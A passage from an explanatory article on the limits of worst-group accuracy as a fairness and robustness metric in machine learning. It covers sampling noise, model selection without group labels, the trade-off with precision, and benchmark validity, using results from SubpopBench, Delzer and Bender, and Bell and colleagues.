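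The same problem makes small gains on images hard to interpret. In one of Delzer and Bender's CelebA experiments, the smallest test group had 165 photographs. Worst-group accuracy was 38.2% (63 photographs) before correction, 39.4% (65) after group DRO and 35.8% (59) after DFR. Group DRO therefore classified two more photographs correctly than the uncorrected model, and DFR classified four fewer.

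### Choosing a model without group labels

Researchers often use worst-group accuracy on validation data to choose settings and stopping points, which requires group labels for those data. Yang and colleagues tested whether a simpler score could replace worst-group accuracy for this purpose. Their benchmark, SubpopBench, covers 20 training methods and 12 datasets of photographs, text, clinical notes and chest X-rays. For each method, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, then trained with the best combination three times. They trained more than 10,000 models in total.

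For six of the datasets, they compared several rules for deciding, without group labels, when to stop training. The table shows how many points of worst-group test accuracy two of these rules lost compared with an oracle that always picked the best stopping point. Worst-class accuracy is the accuracy on whichever label the model predicts less well, so it needs no group labels.

| Dataset | Choosing by worst-class accuracy | Choosing by overall accuracy |
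|---|---|---|
| CelebA | −5.0 | −18.6 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | −0.4 | −30.9 |
| CivilComments | −3.2 | −13.7 |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | −0.9 | −5.1 |
| MIMICNotes (clinical notes) | −0.1 | −19.9 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| Average | −1.8 | −15.0 |

Worst-class accuracy was a good substitute on these datasets, but it would not work everywhere. For the cows and camels in the introduction, it would favour the rule that uses only the background, which is 95% accurate on each animal. Worst-class accuracy can reveal a misleading cue only if the cue lowers accuracy more on one class than on the other, or if the cue is less closely tied to the label in the validation data than in the training data.

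Waterbirds has validation data of that kind, and Le and colleagues point out how much this helps. They got 75.5% by retraining the last layer on class-balanced training images without group labels, while an earlier study that drew class-balanced images from the validation set got 92.6%.

SubpopBench also shows that a gain in worst-group accuracy can have several causes. Yang and colleagues sorted the datasets by main type of shift and measured the effect of balancing the data used to train the final layer. Worst-group accuracy rose by 8.1 points for spurious correlations and 11.9 points for class imbalance. It did not change for attribute imbalance, and it fell by 0.4 points when test data contained attributes absent from training. A method's average gain over many datasets therefore depends heavily on which shifts those datasets contain, and it may mostly reflect better handling of rare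 classes.

### The trade-off with precision

A model with higher worst-group accuracy can have lower precision, meaning that a smaller share of its positive predictions are correct. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have higher accuracy on a test set with equal-sized groups, but lower worst-case precision.

A hypothetical screening test shows how this happens. Among 1,000 patients, 100 are ill, and the two groups are the ill and the healthy.

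| | Cautious model | Sensitive model |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients detected | 60 of 100 | 85 of 100 |
| Healthy patients cleared | 882 of 900 | 765 of 900 |
| False alarms | 18 | 135 |
| Worst-group accuracy | 60% | 85% |
| Precision | 77% | 39% |

The sensitive model has much higher worst-group accuracy, although most of its alarms are false. Doctors might still prefer it if a second test is cheap and a missed illness is dangerous, but to decide they would need to know both its worst-group accuracy and how many of its alarms are false. Yang and colleagues consider the trade-off alarming for medical diagnosis and recommend reporting more than one metric.

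Precision depends on how common the illness is, so the same model would have a different precision in another clinic even if its accuracy on ill patients and on healthy patients stayed the same. Worst-group accuracy would not change, which makes it more useful when the model's future mix of users is unknown, while precision is more useful when the mix is known.

### Validation sets with two examples of a group

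Even when validation data have group labels, they may contain too few rare examples to choose a model reliably. In April 2026, Delzer and Bender tested five correction methods on small datasets to imitate fields where data are scarce, such as medicine. For four of their five tasks, they used 800 training images and 200 validation images. Each rare group made up 1% of the data, so it had only 8 training images and 2 validation images.

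Accuracy on a group of two images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Delzer and Bender chose models by average group accuracy, the unweighted mean of the four group accuracies, so one image in a group that small could change a model's score by 12.5 points. Worst-group accuracy would have been even coarser, since one image could change it by up to 50 points.

A large search over settings makes this worse. Suppose every candidate model is right on 40% of a rare group. Each has a 16% chance of classifying both of the group's validation images correctly, so among 20 independent candidates, there is a 97% chance that at least one does. Real candidates are not independent because they make similar mistakes, but a wide search will still tend to find a model that did well by luck.

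Several results fit this explanation. The method P-ClArC removes a cue from the network's internal features at a chosen layer. When Delzer and Bender applied it to a version of CelebA, validation accuracy was highest at layer 1, but test accuracy was highest at layer 6. On Follicles, a small set of microscope images of ovarian follicles, they used SpRAy to generate group labels for another method, RR-ClArC. Validation accuracy then had no meaningful relation to test accuracy, and the chosen model's average group accuracy was 68.8%, below the uncorrected network's 72.5%. Follicles had more than two validation images per group, so inaccurate labels probably caused much of that failure.

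Methods with few settings, such as group DRO and DFR, offered fewer chances to pick a model that scored well by chance. The most consistent method, CFKD, needed no group labels. It generates altered images and has a teacher check them. The teacher here was a network trained on balanced data, an advantage the other methods lacked. These results come from very small datasets and one type of network, so they do not show that model selection fails on Waterbirds or CivilComments, which have far more validation examples.

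### Benchmarks that rank methods differently

Worst-group accuracy depends on the dataset, so a method's rank can change from one benchmark to another. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published SubpopBench scores across datasets. DFR, the best method on Waterbirds, was second worst on NICO++, a set of photographs with 60 classes and six settings such as grass, rock and water. Scores on the two datasets were negatively correlated across methods.

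They therefore propose three tests that a benchmark should pass before researchers use it to compare methods:

1. **ERM failure.** Ordinary training should do clearly worse on some groups than on others. Bell and colleagues measure this by the standard deviation of ERM's group accuracies.
2. **Discriminative power.** Different methods should get different scores. The measure is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
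3. **Convergent validity.** A benchmark should agree most with benchmarks that pose a similar problem.

The third test needs a way to say which problems are similar. Bell and colleagues define a statistic $K$ for the difficulty that a spurious correlation adds:

$$K=\log\frac{P(Y_{\text{worst}}\mid X_{\text{worst}},M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y_{\text{worst}}\mid X_{\text{worst}},M_{\text{ERM}})}$$

Here $X_{\text{worst}}$ and $Y_{\text{worst}}$ are the inputs and labels of the worst test group. $M_{\text{ERM}}$ is a network trained with ERM, and $M_{\text{RW}}$ is the same network trained with more weight on small groups. $K$ is positive if the reweighted network gives the correct labels a higher probability than the ERM network does. A large value suggests that the misleading cue is a main source of difficulty. A value near zero suggests that something else makes the group hard.

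Bell and colleagues checked the statistic on altered versions of Waterbirds. $K$ rose when they strengthened the link between bird and background or added noise to the birds, and it fell when they added noise to the backgrounds. Noise does not change how often each label occurs with each background, so a purely statistical measure of that link would stay the same when noise is added.

For each benchmark, they then measured how quickly its agreement with the others fell as the difference in $K$ grew. A higher validity number means the benchmark agreed more with similar benchmarks than with dissimilar ones.

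| Benchmark | $K$ | ERM failure | Discriminative power | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| ImageNet backgrounds | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |

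The ImageNet backgrounds dataset, from the Backgrounds Challenge, fails all three tests, while MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants fail only the third. Bell and colleagues built Animals vs. Plants as a control with no usable spurious correlation, so its failure suggests that the test works. MultiNLI's $K$ is slightly negative, which fits the view of Yang and colleagues that its main shift is attribute imbalance. The ImageNet backgrounds result applies to using the dataset for ranking correction methods when no group labels are available, so it does not affect the background gap that Xiao and colleagues measured by swapping backgrounds.

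Some of the passing scores are also less reliable than they look. Agreement with Citybirds, a near copy of Waterbirds that Bell and colleagues made with urban and rural backgrounds, probably raised the Waterbirds score. The two have the same $K$ and the same validity. CivilComments had no suitable benchmark to compare with, because $K$ is not comparable between image and language networks and the other language benchmark, MultiNLI, had failed.

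The reversal between Waterbirds and NICO++ also depends on the set-up. DFR scored highest on both datasets in the SubpopBench results for models trained and tuned without group labels, with 89.0% on Waterbirds and 38.0% on NICO++. When Bell and colleagues ran the methods themselves with group labels available, LISA scored highest on Waterbirds.

Noise may also explain part of the disagreement. The 17,483 test images in NICO++ would average about 49 per group if all 360 combinations of class and setting occurred. At an accuracy of 35%, the standard error for 49 images is nearly 7 points, more than the 5.8-point standard deviation between methods in the published scores. In the runs by Bell and colleagues, group DRO, simple resampling and the best method scored 33.33%, 35.56% and 37.78% on NICO++. These scores equal 15/45, 16/45 and 17/45, which could result from averaging three runs on a group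 of 15 images.

Bell and colleagues suggest that someone with a new dataset should compute its $K$ and use the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest $K$. On five of the eight datasets they tested, this rule matched or beat two ways of choosing a method by its average over benchmarks. It gained at most 2.2 points over the usual choice, the method with the best average over all benchmarks, and lost 3.6 points on MetaShift. Group DRO, resampling, reweighting and a method that retrains the final layer on balanced classes did fairly well on most benchmarks, so they are reasonable choices when no similar benchmark exists.

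### Losses in other groups and unequal difficulty

Worst-group accuracy depends only on the group with the lowest accuracy. Suppose one model has group accuracies of 95%, 94%, 93% and 80%, and another has 81% in all four groups. The second model has higher worst-group accuracy, although it is 1 point better in one group and 12 to 14 points worse in the others. Losses in the other groups cannot by themselves raise the minimum, but a method that slightly improves the worst group can score higher even if accuracy falls sharply in the others.

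Le and colleagues' CelebA results contain a milder case. When they grouped the photographs by hair colour and age, group DRO raised accuracy on the rarest group from 88.2% to 89.8%, but the lowest group accuracy fell from 88.2% to 85.7%. Their own method, which prunes the network, raised accuracy on the rarest group to 90.5%, but the lowest group accuracy fell to 82.0%. They therefore also report the gap between accuracy on the ordinary test set and accuracy on one with equal-sized groups. This gap can also mislead, because it is zero for a model that is equally bad in every group.

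The best possible accuracy can also differ between groups. If it is 75% for one group and 95% for another, a model that reaches 74% on the first could fall from 94% to 75% on the second without any change in its worst-group accuracy. That score would also look disappointing, even though 74% is close to the best possible for the harder group.

The New York police data are a real example, because better-matched training data did not help. Koh and colleagues raise a related doubt about a medical study, which found that a model detected a larger share of ill patients in some demographic groups than in others. They suggest that this gap might reflect different rates of illness rather than a fault that better training could fix. With enough labelled examples, a test-to-test comparison for each group could separate the two explanations.

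The group with the lowest accuracy can also change after deployment. On FMoW, the large gap between regions appeared only on later images. Koh and colleagues saw a similar effect on PovertyMap, where the gap between urban and rural areas was wider in new countries. Amazon reviews showed no such effect.

### Why researchers still use it

The main argument for worst-group accuracy is that average accuracy can miss a severe failure. In one of Delzer and Bender's Camelyon17 experiments, a network was 99.0% accurate on validation images that had the same link between hospital and label as the training data. Its accuracy on the worst group of a balanced test set was 9.2%. Although they found problems with model selection, Delzer and Bender conclude that scores by group are essential for detecting such failures.

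A low score is also easier to interpret than a high one. If a group has several hundred test examples and the model gets 9% of them right, sampling error cannot explain the result, and developers can use the group's definition to look for the cause. A high score supports only the claim that the model does at least that well, within sampling error, on every named group and therefore on any mixture of those groups. That claim is still useful when the mixture in deployment is unknown.

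Most of the weaknesses come from reducing several accuracies to one number. Publishing each group's accuracy and size, as Koh and colleagues did for CivilComments, lets readers calculate the sampling error, regroup the examples, estimate precision and see which groups lost accuracy. This requires no extra training or labelling, because researchers already need these numbers to find the lowest accuracy.
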